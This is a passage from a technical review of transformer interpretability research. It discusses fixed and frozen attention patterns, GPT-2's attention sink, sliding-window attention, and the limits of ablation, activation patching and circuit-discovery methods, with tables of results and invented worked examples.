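|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on educational web text (FineWeb-edu) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Loss on WikiText-103 | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Retrieving the value paired with a key | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 100% | 97% | 49% |

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair again, and has to give its partner. Choosing at random among the partners in the text would be right about 13 per cent of the time, so MixiT learned essentially nothing about which partner to retrieve.

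Frozen-QK succeeds because freezing the weights doesn't freeze the attention pattern. Leaving out position, the score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top R\, x_j, \qquad R = W_Q^\top W_K / \sqrt{d}.$$

$R$ is random and fixed, but the hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$ change with the text, and training can change how the model computes them. A frozen model can't learn which directions its heads should compare, as an ordinary model can, so it has to learn to write information in the directions they already compare.

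Induction shows how this could work. Suppose an earlier head marks each position with a vector $g(t)$, meaning "preceded by token $t$". A later head with frozen weights gives a marked position the score $e(t_i)^\top R\, g(t_{j-1})$, where $e(t)$ is the vector for token $t$. The model can't adjust $R$, but it can train the earlier head's value and output matrices so that $g(t)$ is close to $R^\top e(t)$. The score then becomes

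$$\big(R^\top e(t_i)\big) \cdot \big(R^\top e(t_{j-1})\big),$$

which tends to be highest when the current token matches the token before position $j$. This is what an induction head needs. In a two-layer Frozen-QK model, Dong and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a second-layer head that attends to the correct value.

A single layer with frozen random queries and keys can provably approximate any continuous function that respects the causal mask. The proof sets no limit on how many heads this takes, so it is little evidence of what a model with eight heads can do. In practice, Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy fell sooner than the ordinary model's as the number of pairs increased. Its loss was also 0.29 nats higher than the ordinary model's on WikiText-103, compared with 0.11 nats higher on web text.

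MixiT did well on tasks that don't require finding a particular token. It classified restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative with 93 per cent accuracy, against the ordinary model's 91 per cent, probably because the words of a review reveal its tone whatever their position. Its poor results on language are not a fair measure of fixed patterns in general, because its matrices are random and training never adjusts them. Training does adjust the patterns in RndEmbQK and FixedSeqQK, so their results better show what a fixed pattern can achieve.

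### Fixing a quarter of the heads midway

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, fixed the attention patterns of only some heads, a less severe test than replacing every head's pattern. They trained a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions and 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text. Halfway through training, they ran it on 32 texts of 4,096 tokens and measured how much each head's pattern varied from text to text. They then replaced the patterns of the 36 least variable heads, a quarter of the total, with fixed patterns close to their averages, and continued training. These heads still copied values from the current text, and their value and output matrices kept training.

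Each fixed pattern has the form

$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\big(a_j + b_{i-j}\big),$$

where $a_j$ depends on the earlier token's place in the text and $b_{i-j}$ on its distance from the current one. This simple form was enough, since using the full average pattern instead changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014 per cent.

Fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77 per cent, or about 0.008 nats. Fixing half of them raised it by 2.5 per cent. The effect also depended on how much training remained:

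| Training completed when a quarter of the heads became fixed | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.2% |

The last row is an ordinary ablation of a finished model, and its effect is about 12 times as large as when the model has half its training left to adapt. Ablating a finished model shows that it uses its heads' usual patterns, but can therefore greatly overstate how much a model needs them.

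The heads that could be fixed were mostly early ones with widely spread attention. In three training runs, 21 to 24 of the 36 selected heads were in the first four layers. The selected heads gave 19 per cent of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41 per cent for other heads at similar depths. They resemble the heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that average over recent text, though their attention reaches further back.

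This result follows partly from how the heads were selected. Li and colleagues scored each head's variation by the average squared change in its attention weights. A head that spreads its attention over 1,000 tokens has weights of about 0.001, so even doubling some of them adds almost nothing to the score. But the score still predicted how much fixing a head immediately hurt the model after they accounted for the head's layer and the spread of its attention, so it also reflects how replaceable the head's attention pattern is.

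They ran controls with a different ordering of the training data and a separate baseline, so the figure for the main method is 0.66 per cent here instead of 0.77:

| Change halfway through training | 36 heads | 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the patterns of the least variable heads | 0.66% | 2.50% |
| Remove the same heads entirely | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Fix the patterns of random heads, with the same number in each layer | 1.28% | 3.63% |

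Fixing the patterns of 36 randomly chosen heads raised the loss nearly twice as much as fixing those of the 36 least variable heads, so the choice of heads matters. Removing the least variable heads altogether raised the loss by only about 0.0014 nats more than fixing their patterns, which suggests that fixing them did little harm mainly because the model hardly needed them. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues gave the selected heads five kinds of fixed pattern, one of them random. Perplexity rose by between 0.66 and 0.78 per cent for all five.

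A later experiment, run after a longer period of ordinary training, supports this reading. It compared the same two methods with removing the 36 heads that a gradient estimate rated least important to the loss. Removing those 36 heads raised perplexity by 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for fixing the least variable heads and 2.0 per cent for removing the least variable heads. For a model that can keep training, removing the heads rated least important therefore works better than fixing the attention patterns of the least variable ones.

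The fixed heads did help in one case. Li and colleagues trained the models from this later experiment to retrieve values from eight key-value pairs, then tested them on more pairs. With 64 pairs, the model with fixed heads was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the ordinary model and 27 to 29 per cent for the models with heads removed. The researchers don't know why the fixed heads helped. The advantage didn't extend to longer texts with the same eight pairs, and fixing heads in a model that had already learned the task didn't reliably reproduce it.

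### Why GPT-2 attends so much to the first token

The 36 selected heads gave only 0.02 per cent of their attention to the first token, whereas GPT-2 small's heads give it more than half of theirs on average, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a position an *attention sink*, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how GPT-2 small produces it.

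Part of each attention score comes from the constant vector $b$ that GPT-2 adds to a head's queries, and is the same whatever the current token is:

$$\Delta_j = b \cdot (W_K\, x_j).$$

Kamoda and colleagues found that this term favours recent tokens in layer 0. In later layers it strongly favours the first token, which receives attention from every later position.

When the first layer's MLP processes $p_1$, the position vector for the first place in the text, it produces very large values in three of the hidden state's 768 numbers. In later layers, the key matrices and the constant query vectors give those three numbers unusually large weight. Multiplying the large values by these weights makes $\Delta_1$ large.

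Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 texts of 40 tokens, including film reviews, mathematics problems and code. In layers 3 to 10, they measured the share of attention that went from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position. If attention were spread equally over all visible tokens, the first position would receive about 3 per cent.

| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
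|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Set the constant query vectors to zero | 25% |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 2% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of the first two tokens | 4% |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point in the model | 56% |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero, keeping its position vector | 56% |
| Stop the key matrices reading the three large numbers | 37% |
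| Stop them reading three random numbers | 56% |

The sink therefore depends on the first position and hardly at all on which word is there. Removing the constant query vectors or the three large numbers leaves much of the sink, so other components must also contribute. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without constant query vectors, without MLPs or without position vectors also have sinks, which they must produce in other ways. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured attention, not loss, so their results don't show whether GPT-2 would predict worse without its sink.

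The sink gets the same score for every query, but its share of the attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. In an invented example, the first of 40 tokens scores 5 and the others score 0, so the first token gets 79 per cent of the attention. If one of the other tokens matches the query and scores 8, it gets 94 per cent and the first token's share falls to 5 per cent. A fixed pattern could reproduce the head's default but not its response to a match. This may be why the method of Li and colleagues avoided such heads, since a jump from under 1 per cent to 94 per cent adds a lot to the variation it measures. Their model may also have had weaker sinks than GPT-2.

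### Limiting attention to a sliding window

Another restriction limits how far back each position can attend, but still lets the attention pattern depend on the text. With a sliding window of four tokens, each position can attend only to itself and the three positions before it. Information can move up to three positions in each layer, so it can travel up to 36 positions across 12 layers.

*MesaNet* (2025) compares transformers trained with attention windows of 4, 16 and 64 tokens with one that can attend to all 2,048. Longer windows clearly improved scores on LAMBADA, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and two reading-comprehension tests. On the other common-sense tests, the model with a four-token window did almost as well as the one with full attention.

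Many standard tests are therefore poor measures of how a model uses earlier text. This affects Xue and colleagues' conclusion that most of their variants keep over 92 per cent of ordinary attention's average accuracy when used in every layer. On their seven tests, guessing scores 39.9 per cent, RndEmbQK 48.0 and ordinary attention 51.9. RndEmbQK thus keeps about 68 per cent of ordinary attention's gain over guessing, and its perplexity is more than twice that of ordinary attention.

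A longer window can weaken a model's memory for distant text. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) describes models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters that combine sliding-window attention with linear attention layers, which have no limit on distance. Among windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens, only the shortest led to noticeably worse results on short reasoning tests. But when the models had to find an item hidden in 131,000 tokens, those with shorter windows succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, and the one with the longest window almost never did. The paper suggests that when the window is long, the linear layers get too little training in recalling distant text.

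Researchers can also impose windows on a trained model, but a window that excludes the first token removes the attention sink. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) therefore let restricted heads attend to the first 16 tokens as well as the most recent 112. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they could permanently restrict up to 60 per cent of heads without lowering scores on long-text tests. They could restrict up to 90 per cent when they chose the heads separately for each token, picking those that already attended mostly within the window. Many heads therefore need distant text only for some tokens, so a single label such as "local" or "long-range" describes them poorly.

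## What an ablation result can and cannot establish

If the loss rises when researchers ablate a head, the result directly shows only that the replacement they used made this model's predictions worse on these texts. Researchers usually want to conclude more, such as that the head carries a certain piece of information or that the model couldn't predict well without it. To support either conclusion, they have to rule out other explanations of the same result.

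### What the replacement puts in

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the text that later layers would have used. Spoofing gives later layers false information, so that the model treats the text as a different one or has to process a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the ablated component contributed.

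In an invented example, a head outputs 8 when the first name in a prompt is the right answer and 2 when the second name is. Both cases are equally common. A later layer subtracts 5, which leaves a logit difference of 3 or −3 between the first name and the second. The harm is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, counting only the two names:

| Replacement for the head's output | Logit difference | Average harm (nats) |
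|---|---|---|
| Zero | Always −5 | 2.32 |
| The output on a random prompt | 3 or −3, whatever the right answer | 1.36 |
| The mean output, 5 | Always 0 | 0.50 |

None of the three replacements contains information about the prompt, so they all delete the same amount of information. Their effects differ because of spoofing. Zero makes the model favour the second name every time, and a random prompt's output makes it strongly favour the wrong name half the time. The mean leaves it favouring neither name. But the head never outputs the mean, 5, in the intact model either, and a more complex later layer might respond badly to it.

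Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, on two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons lowered the right option's lead by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and neither did replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other questions. Those activations typically had a size of about 2.5 and differed from their average by only about 0.1, so zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. The drop is therefore not evidence that the neurons hold information about a particular capital. The punctuation results in fine-tuned GPT-2 small are open to a similar doubt, because most of the hidden states in that test were zero.

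No single replacement is right for every question. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections matters only because it carries position information, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact and zero ablation destroys it, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Researchers have to decide whether working out the position is part of the task they want to explain.

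### The best constant

Li and Janson propose replacing the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. In the invented example, the best constant is 5, the same as the mean. If the first name were right in 90 per cent of prompts, the mean would be 7.4 and the best constant about 6.8.

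On average, the best constant replacement does no more harm than any other replacement chosen without looking at the text. This includes a random replacement, because its harm is an average over the constants it might pick, and none of those does less harm than the best one. Any harm from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the rest of the model.

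On the name task in GPT-2 small, most of the total harm was this extra harm. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much harm as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful test, which substitutes activations from the same prompt with other names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

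The method also makes the circuit that researchers found by hand for this task look better. Under optimal ablation, an automated search for a circuit of the same size reduced the harm by only 29 per cent. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits reduced it by 84 to 85 per cent, which would suggest that the researchers missed a lot.

When a test ablates most of the model, fitting the constants can inflate a circuit's score. Each ablated component gets its own fitted vector, and together these vectors can supply information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next. Optimal ablation therefore seems safer for ranking single components than for judging how complete a circuit is.

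### Keeping the token and erasing its context

A constant also erases the identity of the token at a position, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model has *added* to that token. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, use a different average for each token:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h^{(\ell)}_t(x') \;\big|\; x'_t = x_t\,\big].$$

The replacement is the average hidden state after $\ell$ layers at position $t$, over inputs $x'$ that have the same token at that position. In "42 + 20 − 15", the replacement for the hidden state at "20" is an average over problems that have 20 in that position and other numbers elsewhere. It keeps the 20 and the fact that this is an arithmetic problem but erases the 42, whereas an ordinary mean would erase the 20 as well.

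One study tested Llama 3 8B on adding three numbers. When the hidden state at every position was replaced with its average after 15 layers, almost half of the network, the model still gave nearly all of its usual right answers. When this was done after 16 layers, it failed. The study then let only the last position attend to the others, and only in the next two layers. The model still gave 99.5 per cent of its usual right answers.

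With four other ways of withholding context in those early layers, the model got no answers right. One copied the original token vectors forward, and another let each token attend only to itself and the start token. The more careful average shows that the model doesn't have to combine the numbers early, at least for sums, but anyone who had tried only the other four methods would have concluded that it does. Under the averaging method, the model solved at most 2 per cent of the word problems and Python programs that it could solve when intact.

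The method needs many inputs with the same layout, and Llama 3 8B is much larger than GPT-2. But a version for ordinary text could help provide a baseline that the study of myopic training lacked, in which heads read only the identity of earlier tokens. Averaging each token's hidden state over many contexts in a trained GPT-2 small would give an estimate of this baseline.

### When one removal misleads

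A single ablation can also mislead when the replacement is perfect. Suppose two heads support an answer with a logit difference of 4, and the difference falls to 0 without their help:

| Heads removed | Fall if either head is enough | Fall if both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| A and B together | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the separate falls | 0 | 8 |

If either head is enough, separate tests find nothing. If both are needed, the separate falls add up to twice the whole, so it makes no sense to say that each head provides a share of the answer. Yavuz measures the departure from simple addition as

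$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the fall from removing a set of components. Here $I$ is 4 if either head is enough and −4 if both are needed.

Restoring components can lead to the opposite conclusion from removing them, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. If both heads are needed, restoring only one has no effect.

Zhang and Nanda damaged the subject's name in a factual prompt to GPT-2 XL, then restored the MLP outputs at the name's last token. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring layers at once had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers may do part of the computation jointly, or restoring a block may stop damaged information from entering between them. Either way, restoring a wide block can make a fact look more concentrated in a few layers than it is.

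GPT-2 small has both kinds of dependence. Other heads seem able to replace L4H11 in copying, and the backup heads made the name movers look less important than they were. As an example of the other kind, He and colleagues found that copying one head's output from a second prompt switched the model to that prompt's answer in at most 7.3 per cent of cases. Copying the outputs of the best pair did so in 46.6 per cent, and of a set of three in more than 90 per cent. Three heads acting separately could account for at most 22 per cent. Some of this excess may come from the scoring, since an answer switches only when the combined effect passes a threshold, so heads whose effects on the logits only add up could produce the same jump.

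Testing every combination of neurons in a small group shows which combinations have an effect. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions had two steps, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the neurons' activations from a simpler question, whose answer is the intermediate one (here, Simba), made the models prefer that answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

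Changing the answer never required all 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Two such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead and in 4 of the 13 where it had a large lead. This difference is roughly what one would expect from simple arithmetic, because a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn, which leaves more of the 12 for a second subset.

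Copying in activations from an unrelated question also removed a median of 85 to 92 per cent of the right answer's lead, depending on the model. Much of the effect therefore comes from disruption, and only part of it comes from copying in "Simba".

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets. Researchers can test every pair but not every set, so they need another way to choose which heads to remove together, such as the connections in the weights that Wang used.

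### Metrics, prompts and controls

Whether researchers detect a head can depend on how they measure the effect of an intervention. Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small on the name task and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They detected L11H10, one of the two heads that work against the right name, when they measured logit difference but not when they measured probability. They had corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which left "Mary" with a probability of 0.03 as the next word. Patching a head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, barely more than the fall of 0.027 needed for detection.

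The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, adding strong noise to the subject's vectors gave a clear peak in the measured effect of the MLPs around layer 16. Swapping in another subject gave a much weaker peak, and across several versions of the test the peak with noise was two to five times as high. In GPT-2 small, noise seems to disrupt the mechanism itself as well as remove information. The name mover heads normally put 58 per cent of their attention on the right name. After a swap of names they keep the same pattern with the roles reversed, but after noise they divide their attention almost evenly between the two names.

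The choice of word to corrupt changes the result, because each choice traces a different piece of information through the model. Corrupting the second "John" failed to reveal most of the three name movers, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three with almost every method.

Researchers use random controls to check that an ablation does more damage than any similar removal would, and GPT-Neo's collapse under random ablations shows why this check is necessary. But components can pass it without being specific to the task. Yavuz's 12 neurons passed it in the test on capitals, where they apparently held nothing specific to the question. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), removing circuits made of whole components did more damage than removing random sets of the same size, but circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. To show that a set of components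 serves one task in particular, researchers also have to test how removing it affects other tasks.

### Effects from a direction the model doesn't use

Patching a single direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which was the objection to Merullo and colleagues' channels. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this with a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units. The units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit normally affects the output. Suppose the input is 1, and we patch the direction that combines the first two units equally, using its value from a run on the input 5. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, the same output we would get by patching the third unit.

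The paper reports the same effect in GPT-2 small. The researchers searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that conveys which name came first. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 47 per cent, while patching the whole MLP activation raised it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the reduction fell from 47 to 13.5 per cent. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream at the same depth lowered the logit difference by 141 per cent, enough to reverse the average preference, and the same check reduced this only to 128 per cent.

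Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that this check can also reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the true carrier. Removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the true carrier also counts as an illusion by this check. They add that the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would read as a failure to find anything.

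The reply is right that the check alone can't settle the matter. The comparison with the whole MLP is harder to dismiss, because one part of the MLP had a large effect and the whole MLP did not. This could happen if two signals in the MLP normally cancel, which Wu and colleagues would count as a real fact about the network. But the original paper argues that such directions should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating heads, and it seems unlikely that all of those MLPs contain cancelling signals. The low switching rate is weaker evidence against the direction, since one of several contributors can matter without changing the answer on its own.

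### Whether a circuit is the only one

If researchers repeat an analysis with other prompts or settings, they may get a different circuit. They usually compare two circuits by the Jaccard index, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025):

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two sets of connections. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 score 60/140, or 0.43.

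Automated methods can find noticeably different circuits in different samples of the same kind of prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a more stable method and tests it on GPT-2 small and other models. It still reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. On the name task, Nainani and colleagues found circuits for prompts with extra mentions of "Mary" that still shared 92 and 85 per cent of their connections with the original circuit.

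Ablation results also depend on the researchers' choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the type of ablation, the metric, the size of the circuit and the prompts in a model with 144 heads and 12 MLPs. On its measure of instability, the circuits scored 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The choices therefore change which circuit is found, but they don't make it arbitrary. *CIRCUS* (2026) suggests running many settings and trusting the connections that keep appearing. This makes the result depend less on an arbitrary threshold, but a connection could recur because every setting shares the same flaw.

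More than one circuit can explain the same behaviour, even when the method used to find them isn't noisy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits in a small network can each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the network scores the right answer clearly above the others, the small difference between the circuits' outputs doesn't change the answer.

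The proof doesn't imply that every such circuit describes how the intact model works, since some may match it by numerical coincidence. Under some standards, there are no alternatives. In each of the five retrained GPT-2 small models that He and colleagues tested, exactly one pair of heads could switch the answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

### What a model uses and what it could do without

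Ablating a finished model tests what that model uses, and retraining tests what a model of its kind could do without. Optimal ablation lies between them. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $\bar a$ for the removed part's mean output and $L$ for the loss on text, then

$$\min_{\theta, a} L(\theta, a) \;\le\; \min_{a} L(\hat\theta, a) \;\le\; L(\hat\theta, \bar a).$$

The whole model adapts on the left, only the constant adapts in the middle, and nothing adapts on the right. Li and colleagues fixed attention patterns at different points in training and found that the difference can be large.

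A large loss after retraining is evidence that the missing part is hard to replace, but only if the restricted model trained properly, which the "Non-approximate" attention model did not.

| Case | Intervention | Held fixed | Claim supported | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant content words (Khandelwal and colleagues) | Delete them at test time | The trained model | The LSTM uses them | The altered text is unlike anything in training |
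| Distant text reduced to nouns and verbs (O'Connor and Andreas) | Retrain on the altered text | Architecture | These words hold most of the usable information | An ordinary model may use other words too |
| Copying in GPT-2 small (Wang) | Mean-ablate 30 heads | All other parts | Copying depends on the group | The heads also do other work, which the ablation disrupts |
| Choosing a name (*Interpretability in the Wild*) | Mean-ablate all heads outside the circuit | MLPs and the circuit's heads | The 26 heads are nearly sufficient | Other circuits may pass, and the score depends on the test |
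| Commas in Pythia 2.8B (Tigges and colleagues) | Replace the values at commas | Attention patterns | Later predictions read content from the comma | With free attention, the model might read the words instead |
| Facts in GPT-2 XL (Geva and colleagues) | Block attention to the subject | The trained model | The answer depends on reading the subject in middle to upper layers | The blocked heads have to attend elsewhere |
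| Preparing for later tokens (Wu, Morris and Levine) | Train without gradients to earlier positions | Architecture and data | Small models lose little without preparation | Short texts hide the benefit, and other mechanisms may replace it |
| Fixed attention patterns (Xue and colleagues) | Train with one pattern for all texts | Model size | A fixed pattern gives much of the benefit of context | Ordinary models may still depend on flexible patterns |

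Ablation can still rule out many hypotheses. Wang's results rule out the idea that GPT-2 small copies random sequences just as well without its main induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt's results count against the idea that induction heads drive learning from examples in larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports growing calls for claims that an experiment could prove wrong. The three-step account of the name task met this standard, and tests on prompts that repeat both names showed that it was incomplete.

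An ablation result is most convincing when it agrees with evidence that has different weaknesses. Ablation can mislead by giving later layers activations they wouldn't normally receive. Analyzing the weights avoids this problem but doesn't show which inputs occur in practice. Training history shows when a mechanism and an ability appear, but the two may appear together by coincidence. The evidence for induction in small models comes from all three methods, while the evidence for copy suppression by attention head L10H7 comes from weights and ablation.

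Disagreement between a head's connections and its ablation result can be just as useful as agreement. Head L4H11 has strong connections to the induction heads, but removing it alone has little effect, which suggests that other heads do the same job.
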